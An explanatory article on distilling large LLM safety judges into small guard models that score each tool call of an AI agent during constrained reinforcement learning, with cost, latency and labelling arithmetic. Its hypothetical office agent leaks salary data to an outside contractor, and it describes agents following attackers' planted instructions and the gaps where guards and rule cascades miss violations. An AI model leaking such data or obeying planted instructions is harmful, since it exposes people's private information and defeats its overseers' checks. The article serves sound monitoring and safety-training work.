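# Training small guard models from large safety judges to score every action of an AI agent

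## How an agent is trained with a safety cost

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, read the results, edit a file or send a message. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A score for finishing the task doesn't restrict how the agent does it, so developers can also write safety rules and assign a cost to each action that breaks one. People cannot check every action of an agent in training. A large language model can, but it is expensive to run. A much smaller model that has learned from the large one can do the same work cheaply, but makes mistakes of its own.

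A hypothetical office agent is allowed to read mail, edit files and send messages. Its company has one written rule, which forbids sending personnel data to outside addresses. An employee asks the agent to summarize the quarterly budget and get the summary to the finance team. The agent makes nine tool calls. The first six search the mailbox for last quarter's summary, open that thread, open the budget workbook, create a document, write the summary and check the totals. The seventh sends the whole workbook, including the salary sheet, to everyone on the old thread, one of whom is an outside contractor. The last two file the document in a shared folder and tell the employee that the job is done.

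Each tool call is an *action*, which many papers call a "step". The *trajectory* is the whole record of the attempt, from the request through all nine actions and their results. The *prefix* of the seventh action is the part of the trajectory before it. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a run in nearly the same way. Its safety model receives the request, the tool descriptions, the earlier actions with their results, and the agent's proposed next action. The model needs all of this because the employee did ask the agent to send a message, and only the prefix shows that a contractor is on the thread and that the workbook contains salaries.

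Given the same prefix, the agent may act differently each time. It assigns a probability to each action it might take next, and this distribution is its *policy*. Training changes these probabilities. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe an ordinary language model in these terms, with the text so far as the situation and the next word fragment as the action. Given the prefix before the seventh call, the office agent might send the bare summary to the finance team in 90 attempts out of 100 and the workbook to the old thread in the other ten.

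### Reward, cost and budget

The finance team got its summary, so a checker that looks only at the outcome would give the agent the maximum score. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the leak and train on the difference. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) trained a tool-using agent on a single reward that combines a task score U with a safety score S. For tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's environment, the reward was 0.25·U·S + 0.25·S + 0.5·U. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that completes the task safely scores 1, one that completes it but falls for the attack scores 0.5, and one that stays safe but fails the task scores 0.25. Unsafe success therefore scores twice as high as safe failure. The developers may have wanted that, but the formula doesn't let them specify how many unsafe runs they would accept.

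Constrained reinforcement learning supplies that place by keeping two accounts. *Reward* measures whether the agent did the task, *cost* measures what it broke on the way, and the developer sets a *cost budget*, d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its average reward over many attempts, C(π) is its average cost per attempt, and d is the highest average cost the developer allows. If each rule-breaking action costs 1 and every other action costs nothing, C(π) is the average number of violations per attempt, and d = 0.02 allows an average of two violations per hundred attempts. A developer could instead divide by the number of actions, so that d limits the share of actions that break a rule. If each attempt has nine actions, the same d then allows nine times as many violations. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues,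 2026) uses yes-or-no costs so that the budget can be read directly as a rate, but it counts violations per attempt. It tests the method on a gridworld, simulated driving and mathematics.

The formulation is older than language-model agents. It reached chat models through Safe RLHF. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), that method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then caps the average harm. The cost can also measure something other than safety. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies the same scheme to customer-service dialogue, where the cost is the compensation that the agent gives out.

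A training algorithm that only knows how to climb towards a higher score cannot use a side condition as it stands. The standard device, the Lagrangian, folds the condition into the score:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

The bracket is the overspend, the amount by which average cost exceeds the budget. The symbol λ is the *multiplier*, a weight on cost that never goes below zero. Training changes the policy to push L up, while a separate rule changes λ to push L down. When the agent overspends, a larger λ lowers L; when it underspends, a smaller λ does. Hence the update:

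new λ = max(0, λ + η · (Ĉ − d))

Ĉ is the average cost the trainer measured on the latest batch of attempts, and η is a step size that sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-arm policies to avoid collisions, uses a budget of 0.2, a step size of 0.05 and 16 attempts per update. If those attempts average a cost of 0.5, the multiplier λ rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and at that rate it takes 67 updates to climb from 0 to 1. If they average 0.1, λ falls by 0.005. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), which trains a chat model that reads images and text, uses a step size ten times larger and caps the multiplier at 10. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots the multiplier over a short training run. As the update rule implies,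 it rises while the model's cost exceeds the threshold and falls once the cost drops below it.

Adjusting the multiplier during training means nobody has to guess the weight of the safety penalty. *SafeDojo* argues that with a fixed weight, the balance between task and safety depends on a hand-picked number, and an attempt with a high enough reward stays attractive however far it exceeds the budget. Bista warns, however, that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets violations through, and one that reacts too strongly makes the agent overly cautious. The service-agent project had the same problem and replaced the plain update with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that also responds to how large the error is now and how fast it is changing. The update also relies entirely on Ĉ, so a scorer that overstates or understates violations changes the value at which the multiplier settles,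 as Han shows.

Even a perfectly enforced budget limits only the average cost. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on any individual trajectory. At d = 0.02, the office agent can satisfy its constraint and still mail out the salary sheet in one run out of fifty. It can also break the rule far more often early in training, while λ is still rising, which is a good reason to train it with a mock mailbox. The *AgentDoG 1.5* runs used small simulated environments, where leaked files cause no real harm.

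### One verdict or nine

Much of the recent evidence on training with a cost comes from studies that use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task. Suppose it makes eight, of which three succeed and earn 1 and five fail and earn 0. The group average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each success gets an *advantage* of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. The group average replaces the second model that older methods needed to predict how well an attempt should go. To add a cost, *SafeDojo* computes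 the same kind of advantage for cost, scales it by the multiplier, and subtracts it from the reward advantage.

In the office agent example, one of eight attempts leaks the salary sheet. A checker that reads finished runs gives that attempt a cost of 1 and the other seven a cost of 0, so the leaking attempt's cost advantage is +2.65. With the multiplier at 1, training penalizes all nine actions in that attempt with the same weight of 2.65, including opening the mailbox, writing the summary and checking the totals. This happens because the checker's verdict doesn't identify which action leaked the sheet. *AgentDoG 1.5* likewise defines a whole trajectory as unsafe if any one of its steps is.

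*ProAS* (2026) calls the problem "uniform credit assignment", and several papers from 2026 start from it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO's advantage separates successful trajectories from failed ones but does not distinguish the decisions inside them. *Back to the Definition* (2026) adds that a failed run may contain valuable steps and a successful run may contain mistakes. The problem worsens as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, considers a single score tolerable for one-turn reasoning, where an answer is 1,000 to 10,000 tokens long. Agents take from ten to more than a hundred turns, and the survey estimates that with a hundred turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal about any one action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise.

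A single cost for the whole run gives a weak training signal, but not a wrong one. Over enough attempts, the agent will open the budget workbook many times without leaking it, and the increases and decreases in the probability of that harmless action will largely cancel. A cost on every action reduces the number of attempts needed. If only the seventh action costs 1, training can make that action less likely and leave the other eight alone. However, an early action can cause a later breach. If the agent had pasted the salaries into the summary at the fifth call, a later message that was otherwise proper would have spread them. Bista's textbook handles this with a cost advantage for each action, which is the total cost expected after taking the action minus the total cost expected from that point on average. An early action that makes a later violation likely is then assigned part of the cost.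 Labels on single actions provide the data for estimating this advantage.

There is little direct experimental support for the per-action version in agent safety. Outside that field, *ToolSciVer* (2026), which presents a system that checks scientific claims with tools, compares two GRPO runs with the same model, data and reward weights but different penalties for faulty tool use. One run gave coarse feedback on failures, while the other gave graded penalties for malformed calls, failed executions, repeated errors and bad endings. The run with graded penalties trained more smoothly on every curve plotted, from reward to gradient size, but smoother training does not by itself mean fewer violations.

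An agent can also learn from a single safety score per attempt. *SafeDojo* predicts a collision probability for every control step and averages the 16 riskiest steps into one cost per attempt. It raised the rate of successes without collision by 8.25 percentage points over its strongest competitor on the easier of its two test levels. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, reinforcement learning with one safety score per trajectory cut the agent's harm score on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, from 57.5% to 28.5%. The agent's score on the benign tasks in that test also fell, from 83.6% to 64.9%. It may have fallen because harmless actions were penalized along with harmful ones, but the experiment had no run with a cost per action to test this.

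### The large judge and the small guard

Putting a safety cost on every action requires a label for every action. A *large judge* is a large language model that labels a proposed action safe or unsafe, given the prefix and a prompt containing the written safety rules. It needs no further training, and a developer can change the rules by editing the prompt. But running it on every action of a long training run soon becomes the main expense, so developers train a much smaller model, called a *small guard*, to give the labels more cheaply. StepGuard has 4 billion parameters and the *AgentDoG 1.5* guards have 0.8 to 8 billion, while one of the large open models that both projects used for comparison has 397 billion.

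The guard usually learns by *distillation*, in which a small model, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work that compressed groups of models into one. In both guard projects the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which mainly supplied the reasoning. The safe or unsafe label came from the program that generated the practice scenario, since that program had planted any danger in it. GPT-5.4 then wrote an explanation leading to that label, and the student learned to produce both. A guard for an agent in live training has no such label to learn from, so the judge has to supply the label as well as the explanation.

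A guard raises a *false alarm* when it labels a safe action unsafe, and it commits a *miss* when it labels an unsafe action safe. Zheng and colleagues call a guard over-defensive if it leans toward false alarms and under-defensive if it leans toward misses. In deployment, false alarms block useful work and misses let harm through. In training, false alarms penalize the agent for safe actions, and misses leave unsafe actions unpenalized.

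The table below shows how many times each of the four possible outcomes occurred for the standard 4-billion-parameter *AgentDoG 1.5* guard on ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent trajectories that average nine turns. The counts follow from the published precision (69.2%) and recall (80.3%).

| | Guard labels it safe | Guard labels it unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actually safe** | 325 | 178 (false alarms) | 503 |
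| **Actually unsafe** | 98 (misses) | 399 | 497 |

The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe items that the guard labels unsafe (178 of 503, or 35%). The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe items that it labels safe (98 of 497, or 20%). Each rate uses only one row, so neither depends on the test's mix of safe and unsafe items. Precision does depend on that mix, and a test that is half unsafe poorly represents an agent that rarely breaks a rule.

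The same arithmetic gives GPT-5.4, the teacher, a false alarm rate of 40% and a miss rate of 13%. A second version of the 4-billion-parameter guard, which also learned to name the type of risk, classified 78.4% of trajectories correctly, more than GPT-5.4 or the first version. Its false alarm rate fell to 19%, but its miss rate rose to 24%. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the guard that lets the most unsafe runs through.

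These figures are for whole trajectories. On ATBench, the office agent's run would be one entry in the bottom row. For a guard that scores each action, the same run is nine entries, and the guard has to find the one bottom-row entry among eight from the top row.

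## Working out what it costs to judge every action

Scoring every action in the office agent's run takes nine verdicts instead of one, and training takes many thousands of runs. A developer can estimate the cost before training starts from the number of runs, the number of actions in each run, and the amount of text the judge reads and writes for each verdict.

### An example run

The number of attempts comes from *AgentDoG 1.5*, whose reinforcement learning lasted at most 400 updates. For each update, the agent made eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, so a full run contains 400 × 32 × 8 = 102,400 trajectories. The example assumes that these are as long as the trajectories in ATBench, which average nine turns and 3,950 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token). It also treats each turn as one action, so a full run requires 9 × 102,400 = 921,600 judgments.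 The simulated mailboxes and file systems add little to the cost, since one eight-core machine can hold more than 10,000 of the project's practice environments at once.

To judge an action, the judge has to read its prefix. Suppose that the text divides evenly, so that each action and its result take up 439 tokens. The judge then reads 439 tokens for the first action, 878 for the second and all 3,950 for the ninth. Over nine verdicts it reads 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 such portions, or 19,750 tokens, five times the length of the trajectory. For a trajectory of T tokens and n actions:

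tokens read = T · (n + 1) / 2

Over the whole run that comes to 2.02 billion tokens.

Most of this input is repeated text. With prompt caching, a server stores its intermediate calculations for a text and reuses them when the next request opens with the same text. The judge then processes each part of a trajectory only once, which leaves 3,950 × 102,400 = 0.40 billion tokens of new text. The written rules and the trajectory have to come first in each request, in the same order every time, with the question about the newest action at the end, because a change near the top forces the server to process everything after it again. Without caching, sending 1,000 tokens of rules with every judgment would add 0.92 billion tokens of input.

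The judge also generates an explanation with each verdict. If each explanation is 400 tokens long, the run generates 369 million output tokens. The 4-billion-parameter *AgentDoG 1.5* guard produces about that much text per verdict (377 to 493 tokens on average, depending on the test).

Nine actions is short for an agent, and the number of input tokens grows much faster than the number of actions. At the same 439 tokens per action, a trajectory of 100 actions is 11 times as long as the one in the example, but rereading every prefix takes 112 times as many tokens, because both the number of verdicts and the average prefix length grow. Without a cache, a run of such trajectories would need 227 billion input tokens.

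### The bill from a large judge

The table shows what the example run would cost at the list prices on OpenAI's *Flagship models* page on 21 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's top model, and GPT-6.2 Sol is a cheaper one.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens of new input | $8 | $2 |
| Price per million tokens written to the cache | $10 | $2.50 |
| Price per million tokens read from the cache | $0.40 | $0.10 |
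| Price per million tokens of output | $40 | $10 |
| Example run, no cache, 400-token explanations | $30,900 | $7,700 |
| Example run, cache, 400-token explanations | $19,400 | $4,900 |
| Example run, cache, 5-token labels only | $4,900 | $1,200 |

With Astra and no cache, reading costs $16,200 and writing the explanations costs $14,700. The cache cuts the reading cost to $4,700, of which $4,050 pays for storing each piece of text once and $650 for rereading. (The 1,000 tokens of rules would add about $370 at the cached price.) The explanations then make up three quarters of the bill, and a developer who needs only labels can drop them. Dropping them may reduce accuracy somewhat, since the judge no longer works through the case before answering, and it leaves the small guard no explanations to learn from.

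In the hundred-action version of the run, Astra's input alone would cost about $1.8 million without a cache and $134,000 with one. For long-running agents, caching determines whether a developer can afford to judge every action.

Most discounts require waiting for results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which describes an earlier model, lists batch requests at half the standard rate. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI offers 30% off background requests that may take up to two hours and 40% off those that may take up to eight. Waiting two hours for scores at each of 400 updates would take 33 days in total. The discounts suit labels that no update is waiting for, such as those used to train the small guard.

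The choice of judge affects the cost more than any discount does. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had language models judge coding agents' runs step by step. Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini and detected 93% of the runs that went wrong, while GPT-4.1-mini detected 95%. Opus had somewhat better timing, with 93% of its detections coming within three steps of the first bad action, compared with 89% for GPT-4.1-mini. Judges that return only a probability can be cheaper still. At the price Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) paid for their judge in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, scoring all 76,800 single-turn chat responses in one of their training runs would cost about $2.50.

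### How many seconds one verdict takes

A small guard on the developer's own machines has no price per token, but it takes time. One verdict takes

t = time to first token + tokens written × time per token

*AgentDoG 1.5* reports all three quantities for a deployment test. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents, and used the large open model GLM-5.1 to make its decisions. Just before the agent's final reply went out, a guard read the whole trajectory and either released the reply or blocked it. The 4-billion-parameter guard took 0.29 seconds to produce its first token and then wrote 409 tokens at 0.0208 seconds each, for a total of 8.8 seconds. This guard writes its judgment after its analysis, so the trainer or the user has to wait for the whole text, not just for the first token, whose sub-second arrival the paper stresses.

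The table gives the time per verdict for four guards, computed from the ClawSafety runs, and the number of unsafe replies that still reached the user in each of three tests.

| Guard | Tokens written | Seconds per verdict | ClawSafety (16 cases) | AgentHazard (260 cases) | CIK-Bench (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9 | 109 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 8 | 0.18 | 7 | 109 | 32 |
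| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 3 | 0.12 | 4 | 109 | 14 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 367 | 5.6 | 4 | 76 | 30 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 409 | 8.8 | 3 | 70 | 15 |

The number of tokens a guard writes explains nearly all of the difference in response time. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to sort chat messages by type of harm, has ten times as many parameters as the smallest AgentDoG guard but answered 49 times faster because it writes only a label. Some developers drop the written reasoning from their guards for this reason.

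How much the extra seconds helped varied by test. On ClawSafety, which consists of harmful financial operations, Llama Guard 3 let through four unsafe replies and the 4B AgentDoG guard let through three. On CIK-Bench, where the unsafe replies reveal private or dangerous content, Llama Guard 3 did best. On AgentHazard it stopped nothing. The harm in those 260 cases is a reply that leaks hidden prompts, tool descriptions or workspace instructions, and Llama Guard 3 probably missed these leaks because they contain none of the content it learned to recognize. The guards that wrote out their reasoning stopped 33 and 39 of the 109 leaks. Reasoning alone doesn't make a guard good, though, since the 0.8B model reasoned at length on CIK-Bench and stopped only three of 33 unsafe replies. The table also counts only the unsafe replies that got through, so a guard that blocked every reply would have scored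 zero on all three tests. The figures therefore don't show how much harmless work each guard would have stopped.

Times measured on someone else's servers are only a rough guide. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports times for TS-Guard, the paper's own 7-billion-parameter guard model, which judges each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard took 1.36 seconds to write a verdict of about 202 tokens, roughly a third of the time per token that the smaller AgentDoG model needed. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, took 1.98 seconds. AGrail took 8.75 seconds per check. It is a guard agent, a type of system that typically generates a list of safety checks for each action and then tests the action against them, calling a large model along the way. The paper puts this at about eight times the time of a guard model, although its own measurements give 6.4 times. AGrail was also less accurate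 on actions recorded from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the agent's data. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 58, compared with 86 for TS-Guard.

At 8.8 seconds per verdict, the small guard needs 2,250 hours to produce 921,600 verdicts one at a time, but servers can process many requests at once. If one graphics processor handles 64 at once without slowing down, the job takes 35 processor-hours and costs about $105 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The assumption about 64 requests is generous, but even if the true cost is ten times higher, the guard costs about $1,050 per run, compared with $19,400 for the large judge, Astra, with explanations. Training the guard also requires labels, and 20,000 verdicts from Astra cost about $420 at its cached rate of 2.1 cents each.

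The guard has a much smaller advantage over a cheap judge that writes only labels. GPT-6.2 Sol would label the whole example run for $1,200, so a team that plans a single run of short tasks may reasonably skip the guard. The guard is worth training when the team trains repeatedly, when trajectories are long, or when the rollout cannot wait for an outside provider.

### When the guard scores

How much the time the guard takes per verdict lengthens a training run depends on whether it scores actions after the agent has finished its attempts, alongside the agent during the attempts, or before each action runs.

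Let n be the number of actions per attempt (nine) and N the number of verdicts per update (32 × 8 × 9 = 2,304). Let t be the seconds per verdict, c the number of verdicts the guard's servers can produce at once, and G the duration of the rollout, the part of each update when the agent makes its attempts. The table uses the 4B guard's 8.8 seconds for t and assumes that G is at least two minutes.

| When the guard scores | Time added to each update | With c = 256 | With c = 2,304 |
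|---|---|---|---|
| After the rollout | N · t / c, and at least t | 79 s | 8.8 s |
| Alongside the rollout | N · t / c − G, and at least t | 8.8 s | 8.8 s |
| Before each action runs | n · t, if c covers every attempt | 79 s | 79 s |

Over 400 updates, 79 seconds add up to 8.8 hours and 8.8 seconds to just under an hour.

If the guard scores actions after the rollout, only throughput matters, because no single verdict is urgent. Doubling the number of servers halves the wait, until the wait is as short as the time one verdict takes. If the guard instead scores each action as soon as the agent has taken it, most of the scoring happens while the agent is still working, and only the verdicts on the last actions are outstanding when the rollout ends. However, the guard and the agent then need servers at the same time, whereas a guard that runs after the rollout can reuse the agent's machines.

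Checking each action before it runs makes the agent wait nine times per attempt, one after another. With 256 attempts in progress, 256 servers' worth of capacity is enough to avoid a queue, and beyond that only faster verdicts shorten the waits. At Llama Guard 3's 0.12 seconds per check, the nine checks add about one second to each update and seven minutes to the whole run.

Training in a simulated environment rarely needs a check before each action, because the trainer uses the labels only once the batch is complete. The check becomes necessary when the agent's actions have real effects, or when the guard's verdict is meant to change what the agent does next. Mou and colleagues built a system in which the guard's analysis of a risky call goes back to the agent so that it can try something else. On AgentDojo, an agent based on GPT-4o needed 3.8 steps per task with the guard and 6.4 without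 it, because it no longer used steps on the attackers' instructions. But its input grew by 36%, and that of an agent based on a smaller open model grew by 89%. Both agents were already trained, and an agent that received such hints during training might come to depend on them.

*AgentDoG 1.5* gives two deployment reasons for checking only once, before the final reply. The first is delay, since long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls in a row and a check after each would make the agent noticeably slower. At 8.8 seconds per verdict, a hundred calls would add nearly 15 minutes. A guard that writes only a label would add 12 seconds for the same hundred calls, so delay is a strong objection to guards that reason at length but a weak one to the others. The second reason is compatibility. Agent frameworks differ in where they let outside code step in, but the widely used ones all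 allow it just before the final reply.

A single late check can't undo earlier actions. In its run, the office agent sends the salary sheet at the seventh call, so a guard that reads the trajectory just before the closing message finds the leak after the contractor has received the sheet. The tests in the deployment table leave out such cases, because the developers kept only those in which blocking the final reply could still prevent the harm. They acknowledge this limit and recommend adding permission rules, checks on selected tool calls, and human approval for high-risk actions.

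### Judging fewer actions

A developer can also save money by judging less. The next table shows the cost of several schemes for the example run with GPT-6.2 Astra, caching and 400-token explanations. In the table, "sensitive" means the office agent's seventh and eighth calls, which send a message and file a document in a shared folder.

| What the judge scores | Verdicts | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 921,600 | $19,400 |
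| Each finished trajectory, once | 102,400 | $4,900 |
| The two sensitive actions in each trajectory | 204,800 | $7,000 |
| Every action in a random tenth of trajectories | 92,160 | $1,900 |
| A random tenth of all actions | 92,160 | $3,100 |

One verdict per trajectory, as in the *AgentDoG 1.5* training runs, is enough when tasks are short or attempts are plentiful. For $4,900, a developer can buy either one explained verdict per trajectory or an unexplained label on each of its nine actions. The nine labels are better for training that penalizes individual actions, if the judge is accurate without writing an explanation. A judge could also read each finished trajectory once and give all nine verdicts in one answer. That would avoid rereading, but the judge would know how the run ended when it assessed the early actions, and a small guard working during the rollout will not.

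Scoring only sensitive tools works when the rules concern a few kinds of action, as the office agent's rule about outside addresses does. Almost all the saving comes from the judge writing fewer explanations. It still has to read nearly the whole trajectory to assess a call near the end, so the bill falls only to 36% of the full price, while the number of verdicts falls to 22%. The judge also never scores the earlier actions that made a breach possible, so the final call gets all the blame. The developer has to choose the tools by what they can do. In the AgentDojo runs that Mou and colleagues labelled, attackers reached their goals by putting harmful details into ordinary functions for sending email or money, which a list of tools with suspicious names would have missed.

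Judging a random subset of attempts gives an unbiased estimate of the average cost, which moves the multiplier, but the estimate is noisy when violations are rare. Suppose the agent leaks data in two attempts out of a hundred. If the judge scores all 256 attempts in an update, the measured average has a standard error of 0.009 around the true value of 0.02. If it scores a random tenth and the trainer scales up the result, the standard error is 0.028, which is larger than the true average. The trainer would have to pool about ten such updates to match the precision of one fully judged update. A random subset is therefore enough for following a slow trend or checking a small guard's work, but it is a poor source of penalties because nine leaks in ten go unscored. Judging whole trajectories takes less computation than judging the same number of scattered actions, because the judge can reuse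 each prefix for the next verdict.

The remaining option is to let simple rules decide the easy cases. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, describe such an arrangement for agents in deployment. It checks each proposed tool call in tiers:

- A program first tests whether the agent has permission to use the tool at all, so that no judge spends time on a call the system would reject anyway.
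- A set of fixed rules then gives the call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files it touches. A call to delete a database scores 0.95. The system approves calls below a low threshold and blocks those above a high one.
- Calls in between go to a language model, which sees the arguments and the agent's recent reasoning and answers "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".
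- If the answer is "uncertain", a further prompt asks whether the call more likely stems from the user's request or from an attacker's planted instruction.

The system also skips the rules and sends the next call straight to the language model when more than 30% of the last 20 actions have broken a constraint, or when the agent has just read text from a suspect source. Lin and colleagues report that the rules alone approve most safe actions with negligible overhead. With one of the agents they tested, the full system reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29%. Because the system also filters inputs and rolls back damage, this result does not isolate the effect of the tiers.

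If the rules settled 60% of the actions in the example run, the judge would write only 40% of the explanations, and the bill would fall to at most about $10,600. The share that a cheap first stage can settle varies widely with the material. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), where the task is to pick the better of two answers, a cheap judge was confident enough to decide 75% of the pairs in one test set and 35% in another, and GPT-6 decided the rest.

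Rules can also make detection less accurate. Felicia and colleagues compared a language model that judged every step with a cascade in which 847 text patterns settled the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to the same model. They tested both on 108 coding runs in which the agent went wrong and 108 in which it did not. The language model alone detected 95% of the bad runs and raised a false alarm on 6% of the good ones, while the cascade detected 76% and raised a false alarm on 44%. The patterns alone raised a false alarm on 78% of the good runs because they respond to wording that also appears in harmless code. In the cascade, the language model never saw the cases that the patterns had decided with confidence, so it could not correct their mistakes.

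When verdicts determine a training penalty, the rules should be able to approve an action but not condemn it. A rule can approve a call that cannot do harm, such as a search of the employee's own mailbox, and every other call goes to the guard or the judge. An overly strict rule then leads to one unnecessary verdict but adds no penalty for a harmless action.

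## Collecting labels for single actions

A small guard learns from thousands of labeled actions. The labels can come from the large judge, a program that writes practice scenarios, an automatic check or a human reviewer. The source affects what the labels cost and what kind of mistake the guard will copy.

### What one example contains

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, a collection of tool calls with a safety label on each call. Each example pairs what the guard will read with the label, and developers can add a written reason. The office agent's seventh call would give this example:

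| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Summarize the quarterly budget and get the summary to the finance team |
| Tool descriptions | What the search, open, edit, send and file tools do, and which arguments they take |
| Prefix | The six earlier calls with their results, including the addresses on the old thread and the sheets in the workbook |
| Candidate action | Send the whole workbook to everyone on the old thread |
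| Label | Unsafe |
| Reason (optional) | The workbook contains salaries, and one recipient is an outside contractor |

The office agent's whole run gives nine examples, one unsafe and eight safe. A developer who has only a verdict on the run cannot recover these labels by copying that verdict to each action. If a run counts as unsafe whenever any of its actions is, a "safe" verdict applies to every action, but copying an "unsafe" verdict would mislabel the eight safe actions as unsafe. Those errors would train the guard to flag actions such as searching a mailbox.

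The order of safe and unsafe actions varies too. In one TS-Bench run, an attacker's instruction leads a counselling agent to call a tool named DestructiveMaintenance on a patient's records. The agent then consults the therapy guide the user had asked for. The first call is labelled unsafe and the second safe. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agents that go wrong without any attacker, allows several risky steps in one run. *ATBench* (2026) doesn't label steps, so its trajectories would need step labels before they could train a guard for single actions.

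Zheng and colleagues found that training a guard on whole runs can make it worse at judging single actions. An earlier AgentDoG guard, trained on whole runs, had a higher average F1 than its base model on three tests of whole runs (77.8 against 63.3), but its accuracy on single actions was 52.5%, compared with the base model's 79.3%. Labels on actions also help a guard judge whole runs. When Zheng and colleagues added labelled prefixes of runs to their own guard's training data and kept the number of examples constant, its average accuracy on the whole-run tests rose from 80.4% to 83.8%.

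### Where the labels come from

The most direct method is to have the large judge label each action the agent takes on its training tasks, so the guard learns from the kind of action it will have to score. But violations are rare. If the agent breaks a rule in two attempts out of a hundred and each attempt has nine actions, one action in 450 is unsafe. Finding 1,000 unsafe actions then takes 450,000 verdicts, which cost about $9,500 at the cached GPT-6.2 Astra price of 2.1 cents each. Collecting them from an office agent that still leaks the workbook in one attempt out of ten would cost about $1,900, so violations are cheapest to collect before safety training starts to work.

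Developers can use a scenario generator instead of searching for unsafe actions. It writes tasks with a danger at a chosen step, so the developer knows in advance which action should be unsafe and can generate as many violations as training requires. But the actions come from a simulated agent, and the dangers are limited to those the generator's developers thought of.

An executable check works where a program can read everything the rule depends on. For the office agent, a script could compare each recipient with the company's domain and look for the salary sheet in the attachment. It would cost almost nothing to run and would give identical calls the same label, but it would miss salaries that the agent had retyped into a summary. Mou and colleagues used a partly automatic check on recorded AgentDojo runs. GPT-4o sorted the tool calls into those that served the user and those that served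 the attacker. A call that served the attacker counted as unsafe if it changed something in the environment. The researchers excluded calls that served the attacker but changed nothing from the test set, because their effect was ambiguous.

Human annotators are the most trusted source of labels and the slowest. In *OS-Sentinel* (2025), which studies agents that operate phones, annotators first judge the complete run and then find the step at which the risk began. In the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench, experts saved effort by marking harmful tools instead of reading every call. Calls to a marked tool were rated 1.0, other calls made for the same malicious request 0.5, and calls for harmless requests 0. A guard trained on these labels can learn to recognize the tool and ignore what the agent does with it.

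The middle rating is for actions that contribute to a harmful request without doing the harm. For example, creating a fake video of two politicians is rated 0.5, and posting it as real is rated 1.0. Of the 731 AgentHarm calls, 315 have the middle rating. TS-Guard classifies 85% of the calls correctly if the middle rating counts as unsafe and 65% if it counts as safe. A developer who wants to turn labels into a penalty for the agent should therefore decide, before collecting any, whether to penalize preparation.

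StepGuard's labels came from planted dangers, and GPT-5.4 wrote only the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues could therefore discard every response that contradicted the label, so the student never trained on GPT-5.4's disagreements. This may be why the student was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the AgentDojo actions (95.7% against 93.9%). It also makes the result weak evidence about a guard that copies a judge's verdicts.

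Two projects come closer. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label 75,180 trajectory prefixes, and *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to annotate every step of existing agent runs. Both trained the guard on the large model's labels. But neither labelled the rollouts of an agent in training. *JANUS* used simulated runs, and *StepSafe* started from earlier safety datasets.

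### How StepGen plants an unsafe action

StepGen, the program that produced StepGuard's training data, builds its examples in groups that share a beginning:

1. **Plan.** A language model, GLM-5.1, receives a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. It drafts a task in which the danger arises naturally, then turns the draft into a list of tool calls with exactly one unsafe call. The plan also records whether each argument comes from the user, an earlier tool result or the system. If a plan has no unsafe call or several, the model tries again, and StepGen drops the scenario after three failures.
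2. **Roll out.** The model acts out the plan while a simulator supplies the tool results. If the danger comes from the environment, for example an instruction hidden in a web page, the simulator places it where the agent will read it before the unsafe call.
3. **Branch.** StepGen keeps everything before the unsafe call and generates the rest again in two safe versions. In one, the agent declines the action. In the other, it notices the danger and carries on with a safe alternative.
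4. **Add harmless uses.** A separate run uses the same tools for a task without any danger. For 15 sensitive tools, such as payment services and the command line, StepGen also adds an authorized call to the same tool.
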